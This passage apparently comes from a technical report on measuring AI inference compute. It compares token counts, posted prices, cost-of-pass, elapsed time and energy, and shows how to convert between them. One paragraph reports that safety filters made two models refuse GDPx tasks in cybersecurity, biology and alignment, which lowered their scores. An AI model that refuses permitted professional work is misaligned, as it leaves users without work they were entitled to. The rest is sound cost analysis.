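Output tokens have the highest price per token but make up only 6 or 7% of either bill. The agents resend the history of their work at every turn, so they read about 950 cached tokens for each token they write. A comparison that counts only output tokens would miss almost all of this cost.

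The price gap between Opus and DeepSeek's model also depends on the type of token. Opus costs 27 times as much for new input, 33 times as much for output and 67 times as much for cached input. For this mix of tokens, it costs 40 times as much. That figure assumes that DeepSeek's model would use as many tokens as Claude did, which is unlikely given how much models differ in their tokenizers and in how long they reason.

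### What a posted rate covers besides compute

The consultancy used flat-rate Claude subscriptions, which cost about $5,500 that month. At list price, the same tokens and the same computation would have cost $140,000, more than 25 times as much. Such discounts vary by vendor. In an October 2026 article, SemiAnalysis valued Anthropic's subscriptions at more than five times OpenAI's.

DeepSeek doubles its rates at peak hours, so these tokens would cost about $3,500 off-peak and $7,000 at peak. DeepSeek is therefore cheaper than the Claude subscriptions off-peak and more expensive at peak, even though neither model changes.

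A permanent price change has the same effect. If a vendor cuts all its rates by a fraction *d*, a budget of *x* dollars buys what *x* / (1 − *d*) dollars bought before, and the model's score curve becomes

*s*_new(*x*) = *s*_old(*x* / (1 − *d*))

After a 50% price cut, the model gets the same score for $1 that it used to get for $2. The tester can redraw the curve of score against price from the old records without running the model again. The price cut doesn't change a curve of score against tokens.

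Rates also depend on how efficiently a provider uses its chips. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, but it can spread the cost by using one reading for many customers' requests at once, which is called batching. The consultancy tried running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a rented server with four Nvidia chips, which cost $440.88 a day. Tom's Hardware reports that the same work with the same model would have cost $184 to $223 a day through DeepSeek's own service. A firm that rents a whole server pays for it even when it is idle.

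Profit margins are harder to see. Mingdeng Du argues in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) that the high price of early reasoning models reflected market power. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, and DeepSeek then offered its reasoning model R1 for $0.55. Du reasons that no firm could profitably charge so little if reasoning were inherently expensive. The price gap doesn't establish OpenAI's margin, because R1 may need less computation per token than o1, and DeepSeek may have accepted a loss to win customers. But a new competitor can push a vendor to cut the price of a model it has sold for months.

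Artificial Analysis even lists a cost of $0.00 per task for K2 Horizon on one benchmark of office work. The model has 375 billion parameters, and the "A23B" in its full name indicates that 23 billion are active, so it performs roughly 46 billion operations per token. The zero may reflect rounding or a free service, but the model still used compute. Estimating compute from a price requires assumptions about all of these factors.

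### How often the cheaper model costs more

Buyers often compare models by their listed prices, without knowing how many tokens each will use. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on 12 sets of tasks and compared the cost of every pair on each set. In 32% of these 336 comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash has a listed price 80% below that of GPT-5.4, for example, but cost 38% more over all the tasks.

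An earlier version of the paper covered nine task sets and found 55 reversals in 252 comparisons, or 21.8%. The costs below come from that version, which lists the cost of every run. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Listed price (input plus output rate per million) | Cost of MMLU-Pro | Cost of SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
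| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | $219.47 | $16.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $6.00 | $7.84 | $2.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | $35.15 | $68.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | $74.01 | $41.23 |

Gemini 3 Flash cost over six times as much as GPT-5.2 on MMLU-Pro and about a quarter as much on SimpleQA. A buyer who chose the cheaper model on one of these tests would therefore have the more expensive model on the other.

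The main cause of these reversals is the amount of hidden reasoning. On one AIME problem about a lottery, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both found the right answer by a similar method, but GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023 tokens and Flash wrote 12,335, almost all of them reasoning. GPT-5.2's answer cost 1.4 cents at $14 per million output tokens, and Flash's cost 3.7 cents at $3 per million. When Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill without the reasoning tokens, the average number of reversals per task set fell from 6.1 to 1.8. The later version of the paper adds tasks for agents, where the number of turns is a further cause because one model can take ten times as many as another on the same task.

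The headline rates need some care because the models didn't all run in comparable configurations. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with reasoning switched off, and GPT-5.2 ran at high effort. In the largest reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku, which has the higher list price, but Flash was reasoning and Haiku wasn't. Haiku is involved in 25 of the 55 reversals, based on a recount from the earlier version's cost table.

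Another nine reversals come from the paper defining the listed price as the sum of the input and output rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a lower sum than GPT-5.2 but a higher input rate, so a buyer couldn't tell from the rates alone which would be cheaper. Without Haiku and this pair, 21 of 180 comparisons are reversals, or about 12%. That is far below one in three, but still too many for a buyer to rely on listed rates.

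A reversal is also sensitive to small price changes. Across all nine task sets, Gemini 3 Flash cost $643 and GPT-5.2 cost $527. If Google had cut its rates by 20%, Flash would have cost $514 for the same answers, making it the cheaper model.

#### Variation between calls

The cost of answering a single question is hard to predict even for one model. Chen and colleagues gave each of 60 AIME problems to each of three models six times. On average, the longest of the six runs used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and in the most extreme case, with GPT-5 Mini, 9.7 times as many. The standard deviation of a problem's token count averaged 29% of the mean.

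This variation matters much less for a total over many questions, because high and low costs partly cancel out. If the 60 problems cost about the same and vary independently, a variation of 29% per problem becomes 29% / √60, or about 4%, for the total. Such noise can't explain the reversals by factors of two or more, but it could explain a cost difference of a few percent.

Cost varies widely between problems, though, and one expensive call can greatly raise the average in a small test. Moon ran Claude Fable 5 once on each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems, at an average cost of 21.6 cents. The median was 10.5 cents, and one call cost $1.99, 31% of the total. Without that call, the average would have been 15.5 cents.

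### Dollars and tokens in opposite orders

Results from November 2026 show that ranking models by dollars spent can give exactly the opposite order to ranking them by output tokens used. On 2 November, SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark of long professional assignments in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. According to Playtech's *Google dă lovitura cu Gemini 4 Carbon*, it has 206 tasks. Models have up to eight hours for each task, and their scores are averages over three attempts.

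| Model | Score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task | Total cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | $51.41 | 548,000 | $94 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 | 594,000 | $27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 | 275,000 | $196 |

Astra cost the most but used the fewest output tokens, while Carbon cost the least but used the most tokens. Whether Carbon got its score with less inference than Astra therefore depends on whether inference is measured in dollars or output tokens.

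List prices explain part of the gap between the two measures. If SemiAnalysis paid the list price of $20 per million output tokens, Opus 5.5's output would account for about $11 of its $51.41. Most of the other $40 would have been spent on input, so output tokens are a poor predictor of total cost here too. We can't tell from either measure which model did the most arithmetic, because the number of active parameters in all three is unknown.

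Parts of the ranking are fragile. Opus's lead over Carbon amounts to only about two of the 206 tasks, and Opus cost more than three times as much. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the models also ran in different scaffolds (Opus in Anthropic's Claude Code, Astra in OpenAI's Codex and Carbon in Google's Antigravity), so each cost reflects both the model and its scaffold.

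SemiAnalysis says that safety filters also lowered the scores of Opus and Astra. Astra moves into first place when SemiAnalysis leaves out the three fields where filters intervened (cybersecurity, biology and alignment). Comparing the models at equal price wouldn't remove this effect, because spending more on a task doesn't help if the model refuses it.

### Charts of score against cost

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that agent tests should control for cost, because calling a model repeatedly can raise accuracy by itself.

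ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, plots each configuration's score against its cost per task. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports results from August 2025, when xAI's Grok 4 solved about 16% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $2 to $4 each and GPT-5 solved 9.9% at $0.73 each. A list of scores would put Grok 4 clearly ahead but leave out that it cost about three to five times as much.

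The configurations worth considering on such a chart form the Pareto frontier, the set of points that no other point beats on both score and cost. In the GDPx results above, Opus and Carbon are on the frontier, but Astra isn't because Carbon scored higher for less money. The best choice on the frontier depends on how much a buyer would pay for a higher score.

Artificial Analysis draws similar charts for its Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks. In September 2026, it found that GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1 for $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable. Astra used 27,000 output tokens and Fable used 78,000. Fable therefore cost 2.3 times as much as Astra but used 2.9 times as many output tokens.

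By early November, the index had moved to version 5, with a different set of benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) lists these results:

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 59 | about $7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 58 | several dollars more than Carbon |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 57 | less than Carbon |
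| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 49 | $12.99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | about a thirteenth of Carbon's |

Fable 5.1 cost 70% more per task than in September, most likely because the tasks had changed. Costs, like scores, are therefore not comparable across versions of an index. Carbon cost more than Astra on this index but less than a third as much on GDPx, so which of two models costs less can depend on the benchmark.

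A higher-scoring model can cost far more per task. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led by 12 points on an Artificial Analysis index for strategy and operations work, but it cost $3.48 per task while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.03, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. At those prices, 116 attempts by DeepSeek cost as much as one by Fable 5. Whether they would be worth more than the single Fable 5 attempt depends on what the buyer can do with a failed attempt.

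### Cost-of-pass

In *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), Erol, El and colleagues compare models by the expected cost of one correct solution, much like the cost per success that AISI and Irregular reported. Let *C* be the average cost of an attempt and *p* the probability that it succeeds. The buyer always pays for one attempt and, with probability 1 − *p*, has to start again. The expected total *E* therefore satisfies

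*E* = *C* + (1 − *p*) × *E*, which gives *E* = *C* / *p*

A model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of $4. A model that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds a tenth of the time has a cost-of-pass of $5, so each success costs more on average even though each attempt costs less.

In Moon's AIME tests at default settings, GPT-5.6 Terra cost 2.5 cents per correct answer, Claude Sonnet 5 cost 7.7 cents and Claude Fable 5 cost 21.6 cents. Only Fable 5 answered all 30 problems correctly, but Terra missed just two and cost less than an eighth as much per correct answer.

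The derivation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of how earlier attempts went, and that the buyer can recognise a correct solution at no cost. If checking an attempt costs *v*, the formula becomes (*C* + *v*) / *p*. The table shows the results of this formula for invented checking costs and the August 2025 results on ARC-AGI-1, the easier set of puzzles.

| Model | Solved | Cost per task | Cost-of-pass, free checking | With $1 per check | With $10 per check |
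|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 16.5% | $0.03 | $0.18 | $6.24 | $60.79 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 54.3% | $0.12 | $0.22 | $2.06 | $18.64 |
| GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 | $0.78 | $2.30 | $16.00 |
| Grok 4 | 68% | $1.00 | $1.47 | $2.94 | $16.18 |

Nano is the best value if checking is free and by far the worst if each check costs $10. As checking becomes more expensive, a model's success rate matters more relative to the cost of running it. For work that a lawyer or engineer has to review, the most accurate model may well be the cheapest overall, even if it costs much more to run.

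As with pass@*k*, using an average success rate makes a model look too good when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate of 25% gives a cost-of-pass of 4*C*, but the easier tasks cost 2.5*C* each and the harder ones 10*C*, an average of 6.25*C*. When attempts cost the same on every task, dividing by the average success rate can understate the true average but never overstate it. Retries also don't help on tasks the model can't solve at all. On ARC-AGI-2, Nano solved 2.5% of the puzzles at $0.03 each, for an apparent cost-of-pass of $1.20, compared with $7.37 for GPT-5. This doesn't mean a buyer could solve the whole set with Nano for $1.20 per puzzle.

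GDPx has the same problem. No model scored above zero in law, so the cost-of-pass in that field is infinite for all of them. Dividing overall cost by overall score gives $428 for Opus, $149 for Carbon and $562 for Astra, but these aren't costs per solved task. Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that some GDPx fields are marked pass-or-fail and others give partial credit, so a score of 12% can include many half-finished assignments that a client wouldn't accept.

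Cost-of-pass also leaves out how much a solution is worth. Erol and colleagues found that common ways of spending more inference compute usually raise cost-of-pass. In OpenAI's tests of o1, for example, taking the most common of 64 answers added nine points of accuracy but multiplied the cost per correct answer by about 57. The extra accuracy isn't worth that much to a student practising for an exam, but it probably is to a company that loses a million dollars whenever an answer is wrong, especially if the company has no way to check the answers and try again.

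### What a clock measures

Elapsed time depends on the service as well as the model. A model that writes *v* tokens per second can write at most *v* × *t* tokens within a limit of *t* seconds. At 50 tokens per second, a model can write 30,000 tokens in ten minutes, and at 150 it can write 90,000. If the slower model's vendor moves it to chips that triple its speed, it will score in ten minutes what it used to score in thirty. The curve shifts even though the model hasn't changed, as it does after a price cut.

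| Change | Elapsed time | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor moves the model to faster chips | Falls | Same |
| More customers use the service at once | Rises | Same |
| The customer pays for priority service | Falls | Same |
| Ten agents divide up the work | Falls | Same, or higher if they duplicate work |

Speed and cost are linked, so a fair comparison of hardware has to hold one of them equal. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* compares the cost of running one DeepSeek model on two chips at the same number of tokens per second per user. It prices Nvidia's chip at $1.86 an hour and AMD's at $1.50. Cost per token also depends on how many users each chip can serve at the chosen speed, so the chip with the lower hourly price isn't necessarily cheaper per token.

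Server load can greatly affect speed. With the consultancy's usual mix of work, its rented server generated at most about 213 tokens per second in total because it spent so much time reprocessing earlier text. If 50 agents shared that capacity equally, each would get about four tokens per second. A timed test on that server would therefore partly measure how many other agents were running.

Parallel agents cause the widest separation between time and compute. Suppose a project has two hours of planning and merging that one agent must do alone, and six hours of work that agents can divide. With *n* agents, it takes

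time = 2 + 6 / *n* hours

Suppose a task has two hours of work that one agent must do alone and six hours that can be divided among agents. One agent would finish in eight hours and six agents in three, although the total work is eight agent-hours either way. If the limit is eight hours of elapsed time, ten agents could do 2 + 10 × 6 = 62 agent-hours of work. An eight-hour limit like the one in GDPx therefore caps how long a client waits, but it doesn't cap compute for a scaffold that can start more agents.

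Testers comparing models by time can reduce these problems by alternating between the models throughout the day and using the same class of service for each.

### Questions that price and time answer well

Price is the right measure for a buyer if it is the price the buyer would actually pay. The call-centre consultancy paid about $1 in subscription fees for each code change it accepted from Claude. DeepSeek would have cost about $0.63 per change for the same work with the same number of tokens. But the consultancy estimated $1.15 to $4.90, because it expected DeepSeek to use more tokens, succeed less often and need Claude to check its work. It went back to Claude, though its decision was partly based on a guess, because security problems had kept DeepSeek from writing any code in the trial. Comparing list prices would have been even worse, because it would have made Claude look 40 times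 as expensive as DeepSeek.

Time is the right measure when there is a deadline, but average time can mislead. In Moon's runs of Sonnet 5 without an effort setting, the median call cost 4.1 cents, while the most expensive 5% cost 24.4 cents or more. Nearly all of that cost was for output, so those calls probably took about six times as long as the median. A service that must answer within a minute should compare models by the share of questions they answer correctly within a minute, on the hardware and service tier it will use.

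Someone assessing what an attacker could do needs to compare models at both equal price and equal time, because money limits how many attempts the attacker can make, and an attack on a company's network may have to finish before the defenders notice it. The attacker's price may differ greatly from the posted one, because an attacker might use a discounted subscription, a stolen account or an open-weight model on rented chips. Attackers also need access to the model. Gemini 4 Carbon's low cost per task on GDPx is of little help to most of them while Google offers the model only to selected cybersecurity teams.

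## Converting one measure of compute into another

So far, each comparison has held a single measure equal for both models. Published results often don't share one. One laboratory may report a score at 1 million tokens per task, and another a score at $5 per task or after three hours. To say which model used more compute, a reader has to convert at least one of the figures along a chain:

tokens → arithmetic → money → elapsed time

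Each step in a conversion uses an assumed rate, such as operations per token or dollars per chip-hour. An error in one rate carries through to every later step.

| Step | What the reader has to assume |
|---|---|
| Tokens to arithmetic | Active parameters, context length, how much text the server had already processed and stored |
| Arithmetic to money | Chip price, share of the chip's peak speed in use, number of requests served together, the vendor's margin |
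| Money to time | Price and speed of the service tier, number of parallel runs, time spent waiting for tools |

### Tokens to arithmetic

As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per active parameter per token, which gives a first estimate of its compute. Suppose model A has 100 billion active parameters and uses 1 million tokens on a task, while model B has 30 billion and uses 4 million.

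A: 2 × (100 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁷ operations

B: 2 × (30 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁶) = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

B uses four times as many tokens as A but only 1.2 times as much arithmetic. They would use the same amount of arithmetic if A had 120 billion active parameters, so a small error in the estimate of A's size is enough to change which model uses more. For closed models, an estimate of size could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

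| Uncertain sizes | A's operations (× 10¹⁷) | B's operations (× 10¹⁷) | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| A has 50 to 200 billion | 1 to 4 | 2.4 | 0.6 to 2.4 |
| B has 15 to 60 billion | 2 | 1.2 to 4.8 | 0.6 to 2.4 |
| Both | 1 to 4 | 1.2 to 4.8 | 0.3 to 4.8 |

A factor-of-two doubt about either model's size leaves open which one used more arithmetic.

Some published totals rest on this kind of guess. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 47 configurations of 22 models on 820 reasoning problems, using about 56 million tokens per configuration. It puts the total at roughly 10²¹ operations "at frontier active-parameter counts". Over 2.6 billion tokens, that implies an average of about 190 billion active parameters. This average is good enough for a rough estimate of the whole study's compute, but not for ranking the models by the number of operations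 they used, because it treats them all as the same size.

#### Attention over long contexts

The rule of thumb also leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier tokens in its context. Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Think or Remember*, add a second term for it:

operations = *c* × (tokens processed) + *β* × (pairs of tokens compared)

A token with *P* tokens before it takes about *c* + *β* × *P* operations, where *c* is about twice the number of active parameters and *β* depends on the number and width of the attention layers. The table applies this formula to four open-weight models, using the paper's values for *c* and *β*.

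| Model | Billions of operations per token, without attention | With 30,000 tokens of context | With 100,000 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.5 | 29 | 84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9 | 32 | 73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48.7 | 60 | 88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.4 | 125 | 272 |

If attention is left out of the count, Qwen3.6-27B appears to do nine times as much arithmetic per token as Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts with about 3 billion active parameters. With attention included and 100,000 tokens of context, the two do almost the same amount. Long contexts add less arithmetic per token to Qwen3.6-27B because only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention. Converting by active parameters alone would therefore be badly wrong for an agent with a long history.

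#### Text the server has already processed

Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, unless it is cached. New tokens still have to attend to cached text.

Wisznia and colleagues work through one call to Qwen3.6-27B. The input is a 16,000-token task, 2,000 tokens of earlier reasoning, a 100-token earlier action and 500 tokens of new text. The model then writes 100 tokens. The last row below extends their calculation to a server that stores nothing.

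| What the server can reuse | Tokens processed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier text | 600 | 34 trillion |
| Earlier input, but not text the model wrote | 2,700 | 150 trillion |
| Nothing | 18,700 | 979 trillion |

If a report gives only the total of 18,700 tokens, the amount of arithmetic is uncertain by a factor of 29, even when the model's design is public.

#### Errors in a known direction

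A rough conversion can still support a ranking if all its errors make the losing model look better. DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compares small models that answer questions about images, and estimates compute as two operations per parameter per output token. DatologyAI's own 4-billion-parameter model used 0.41 trillion operations per correct answer. Qwen3.5-4B, which wrote 1,284 tokens per answer on average, used 14.58 trillion, or 35 times as many.

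DatologyAI argues that the true gap is larger, because the missing attention term would add most to the longest answers. But the count also leaves out the input, which exaggerates the gap. If each question and its image came to 1,000 tokens, both models would have to process them, and the ratio would fall from 35 to about 2.2. The gap therefore depends heavily on the length of the input.

### Arithmetic to money

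Providers pay for chips by the hour, so the next step is to work out how long the arithmetic occupies a chip:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation) × chip price × markup

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the work achieves. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) gives a typical range of 0.3 to 0.6 for inference. For the other two factors, Erdil assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour. He then compared his estimates with 2024 prices for two open-weight models and concluded that providers appeared to charge less than twice their chip rental costs. Both figures are now old, and a closed model's margin may be quite different.

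A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second would take 333 to 667 seconds to perform Model A's 2 × 10¹⁷ operations if it ran at 30% to 60% of that speed. At $2 an hour, this would cost 19 to 37 cents. If the price were one to two times the cost, it would be between 19 and 74 cents, a fourfold range even though the calculation assumes the number of operations is known exactly.

#### Why a shared batch lowers the cost per token

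Utilisation can fall far below 0.3 when a server generates text for only a few users, because reading the weights from memory usually takes much longer than the arithmetic. Batching raises utilisation because each reading of the weights then produces one token for each of many requests.

Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters, all active and each stored in one byte. The chip reads 3 trillion bytes per second, so it needs 10 milliseconds to read the weights. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.06 milliseconds at peak speed. If the chip reads and calculates at the same time, each step takes as long as the slower of the two.

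| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Chip time per token | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 10 ms | $5.56 |
| 10 | 10 ms | 1 ms | $0.56 |
| 100 | 10 ms | 0.1 ms | $0.06 |
| 500 | 30 ms | 0.06 ms | $0.03 |

The arithmetic per token is the same in every row, but the cost falls by a factor of 167. Above about 167 requests per batch, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and a larger batch no longer lowers the cost.

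Long contexts weaken this effect. Requests can share the weights, but the chip also has to read each request's own stored context at every step. Wisznia and colleagues timed Qwen3-8B on one graphics chip with different batch sizes and fitted a line to the time per step. With 16 requests, a context of about 1,300 tokens doubled that time. With a single request, by the fitted line, doubling it would take about 137,000 tokens, well beyond the lengths they measured. Counting only arithmetic, the doubling would come at about 24,000 tokens. An outsider who doesn't know the provider's batch size can't tell which figure applies.

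#### From dollars back to tokens

To convert a dollar figure into another measure of compute, a reader needs to know how many tokens of each kind the money bought. At the September 2026 list prices for Claude Opus 5.5, $5 pays for 250,000 output tokens or 25 million cached input tokens. A cost of $5 per task could therefore describe a long piece of reasoning or a long series of short tool calls.

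### Money to time

How long a dollar of inference lasts depends on the price per token, the generation speed and the number of parallel runs. Suppose a vendor charges $10 per million output tokens and the model writes 50 tokens per second. One dollar buys 100,000 tokens, which take 33 minutes to write. If a premium tier is three times as fast and charges three times as much per token, a dollar buys a third as many tokens and lasts less than four minutes. Ten parallel runs on the ordinary tier would also use up the dollar in less than four minutes, but would produce all 100,000 tokens.

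Dividing the time by the number of parallel runs assumes that the runs never wait for one another. *Share More, Search Less* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which 64 parallel lines of reasoning periodically share what they have found. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the paper varied when the sharing started and stopped.

| When sharing took place | Tokens | Time | Average accuracy of one line |
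|---|---|---|---|
| Started later, continued to the end | 1.52 million | 482 seconds | 57.9% |
| Started later, stopped early | 1.54 million | 395 seconds | 56.8% |
| Started at once, stopped late | 1.43 million | 449 seconds | 53.1% |

The second setting used the most tokens and took the least time. Although every setting used the same model and hardware, converting tokens to time at a single rate of tokens per second would have ranked the settings by time incorrectly.

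These are hours of machine time. Some benchmarks describe a task's difficulty in hours of human work, which need a separate conversion.

### How AISI turned hours and turns into tokens

McFadyen and colleagues needed a common scale to show how far their token budgets exceeded those of published tests. They looked for limits in 61 sources, including papers, model reports and leaderboards. Often there was no stated budget to convert, because 42 sources gave no token limit, 47 gave no time limit and 57 gave no turn limit.

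TerminalBench allows between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes, and published tests on SWE-Bench Pro allow 50 to 250 turns. To convert these limits to tokens, the team took the token counts that its own runs had reached at each limit, averaged them over tasks and runs for each model, and then took the median of the models' averages. The limits converted to 1 million to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 473,000 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro.

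This method avoids guessing a rate such as tokens per turn, which can change with the number of turns. In the SWE-Bench Pro figures, going from 50 turns to 250 multiplies the turns by 5 but the tokens by 34. The average rises from about 9,500 tokens per turn to 64,000, which is consistent with the model reading a longer history at each turn. Multiplying 250 turns by the rate at 50 turns would give 2.4 million tokens instead of 16 million.

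The estimates depend on AISI's setup. A different scaffold might send less history at each turn, and a faster service would fit more tokens into 15 minutes. The median also leaves out differences between the six models. McFadyen and colleagues therefore use the converted limits "only as descriptive reference points", to mark typical budgets on their charts and calculate how much scores rise when models exceed those budgets. Those gains depend on the conversion, but the comparisons between models use token counts the team recorded directly.

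The sources for HLE and HealthBench gave limits in output tokens, 16,000 to 64,000 for HLE and 16,000 for HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues used 64,000 and 16,000 as limits on total tokens, which is also a conversion, at a rate of one to one. This makes little difference for short questions that a model answers in one go, but it would be a serious error for an agent that reads far more than it writes.

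### How well proxies track measured energy and time

Researchers have tested some of these conversions by measuring the time or energy models use. The simple rules work best for similar models on the same machine. In *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models*, Harada, Alba and Luque (2026) ran six models with 1.1 to 7.2 billion parameters on one desktop processor. Parameter count and estimated operations each had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with time and energy per token.

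Those correlations are for single tokens, and the models can rank differently when compared on whole answers. With the most generous processor settings, Qwen2.5-1.5B used 201 joules on an average programming problem, while the smaller TinyLlama-1.1B used 250. Qwen's prompts and answers came to about 340 tokens per problem, compared with 510 for TinyLlama.

The simple proxies do worse across a wider range of models. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) measured the chips' energy use while 86 open-weight models and variants, with up to 400 billion parameters, answered benchmark questions. In 18 to 24% of pairs of configurations, the one that generated more tokens used less energy. Two Gemma models generated almost the same number of tokens, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other.

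Token count had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.79 with energy, compared with 0.28 to 0.52 for active parameters. The rule of thumb multiplies token count by active parameters. That product may well track energy better than either does alone, but these correlations don't measure how well it does.

Yang and Armour also measured how energy per token changes within a long answer. In four models with output limits of up to 128,000 tokens, it was 2.0 to 4.9 times as high in the last stretch as in the first 8,000 tokens. The longer contexts took up more memory, so the server could handle fewer requests at once, while the chips drew almost as much power as before. A fixed rate of energy per token would therefore understate the energy used for long answers.

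The choice of chip had less effect on rankings. The same configurations used between about 0.5 and 2.2 times as much energy on other hardware as on a reference chip, but their order barely changed (rank correlation 0.99). Measurements from one kind of chip are therefore a fairly reliable guide to the order on another, but not to the amount of energy used. The tests kept every server fully loaded, so the results may not apply to lightly used servers. The tests also excluded closed models, which run on chips that outsiders can't meter.

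#### Adding more detail to the formula

A more detailed formula can reduce the error. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) fitted several formulas to energy measurements from 13 models on H100 chips. A formula with one rate per operation and one per memory access had an average error of 39%. Using separate terms for reading the prompt, looking back at the context and producing the next token, each based on the model's dimensions, reduced the error to 12%. The error was 13% for models left out of the fit.

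The formula can also estimate the energy used by cached text. In the paper's example, an 8-billion-parameter model processes 5,000 new input tokens and writes 247. Adding 63,000 cached tokens to the context raises the estimated energy to 4.8 times as much, because the model has to process the whole context for every token it writes. Counting cached tokens as zero would leave out this extra energy. But the formula is based on measurements with inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, so the estimate extrapolates to a context about 17 times as long.

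The fit has other limits. It covers only models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each running on a single chip, and no mixtures of experts. It has no term for batch size, which can change the cost of a token many times over. Applying it to a leading closed model would mean extrapolating in almost every respect.

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates energy per token more simply, by assuming it is proportional to parameter count, with 0.37 joules per output token for a model with 120 billion parameters. At that rate, Qwen3-235B-A22B would use 0.73 joules per token based on its total parameter count, or 0.07 based on its 22 billion active parameters. Yang and Armour measured roughly 3 joules per generated token for a version of this model. Their figure includes the energy for processing the prompt, which explains some of the difference, but either estimate would be a poor substitute for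 the measurement.

The relationship between operations and energy can also depend on the task. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) found that the estimated number of operations correlated with energy when models looked for security flaws in code, but not when they looked for duplicated code. The estimate was an upper limit on the computation per input, and the actual amount could be far lower on simpler tasks.

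### Repricing recorded runs

If a vendor cuts all its prices by the same percentage, a tester can redraw the score curve using only the total cost of each run. To apply another vendor's rates or another server's caching rules to the same work, the tester needs the number of new input, cached input and output tokens in each call, because these can't be recovered from a single total.

Assumptions about caching can change which of two methods uses less compute. Wisznia and colleagues compared two ways of running Qwen3-8B as an agent in ScienceWorld, a text-based world of school science tasks. One sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it at every call and the other left it out. They calculated how much arithmetic 103 pairs of recorded runs would take under different caching rules, with the model's actions and scores unchanged. Leaving the reasoning out took 1.74 times as much arithmetic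 if the server could reuse all the text it had processed, partly because each deletion forced it to reprocess the text that followed. If the server reused nothing, leaving the reasoning out took only 0.34 times as much.

This works only if the model would have done the same things under the new conditions. Wisznia and colleagues divide a change in cost into two parts:

total change = mechanical change + behavioural change

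The mechanical change is the difference in cost when the agent writes the same text, and a tester can calculate it from the records. The behavioural change comes from the agent writing something different, so the tester has to run the agent again to measure it.

The behavioural part can affect scores as well as costs. In the team's agent runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, leaving out earlier reasoning lowered the share of fully correct answers by 9 to 23 percentage points in four models. In ScienceWorld, the same change raised the number of tasks gpt-oss-20b solved from 3 to 20 out of 88. Repricing old runs could not have predicted either result, because it keeps the old answers.

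New prices can change behaviour in the same way. Suppose a scaffold stops every run at $5 and the vendor then halves its prices. A run that reached the limit would now cost $2.50, so the agent could spend another $2.50 on the task. The records end at the old limit, so the tester can't tell from them whether the agent would have gone on to solve it. If prices double instead, the tester can cut each record at the point where the run had cost $2.50 under the old prices, but only if the model didn't know its budget.

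A scaffold that chooses among models by price creates a similar problem. When one model becomes cheaper, the scaffold may send it harder tasks or let it make more attempts, so the old records would no longer match the work the model does.

### Carrying the uncertainty through to the ranking

When several conversions are chained, their uncertainties multiply. Suppose A has 50 to 200 billion active parameters, utilisation is 0.3 to 0.6, and the vendor charges one to two times its chip costs. With the same $2 chip as before, a million tokens from A would cost between 9 cents and $1.48, a sixteenfold range that a single figure such as 40 cents would hide.

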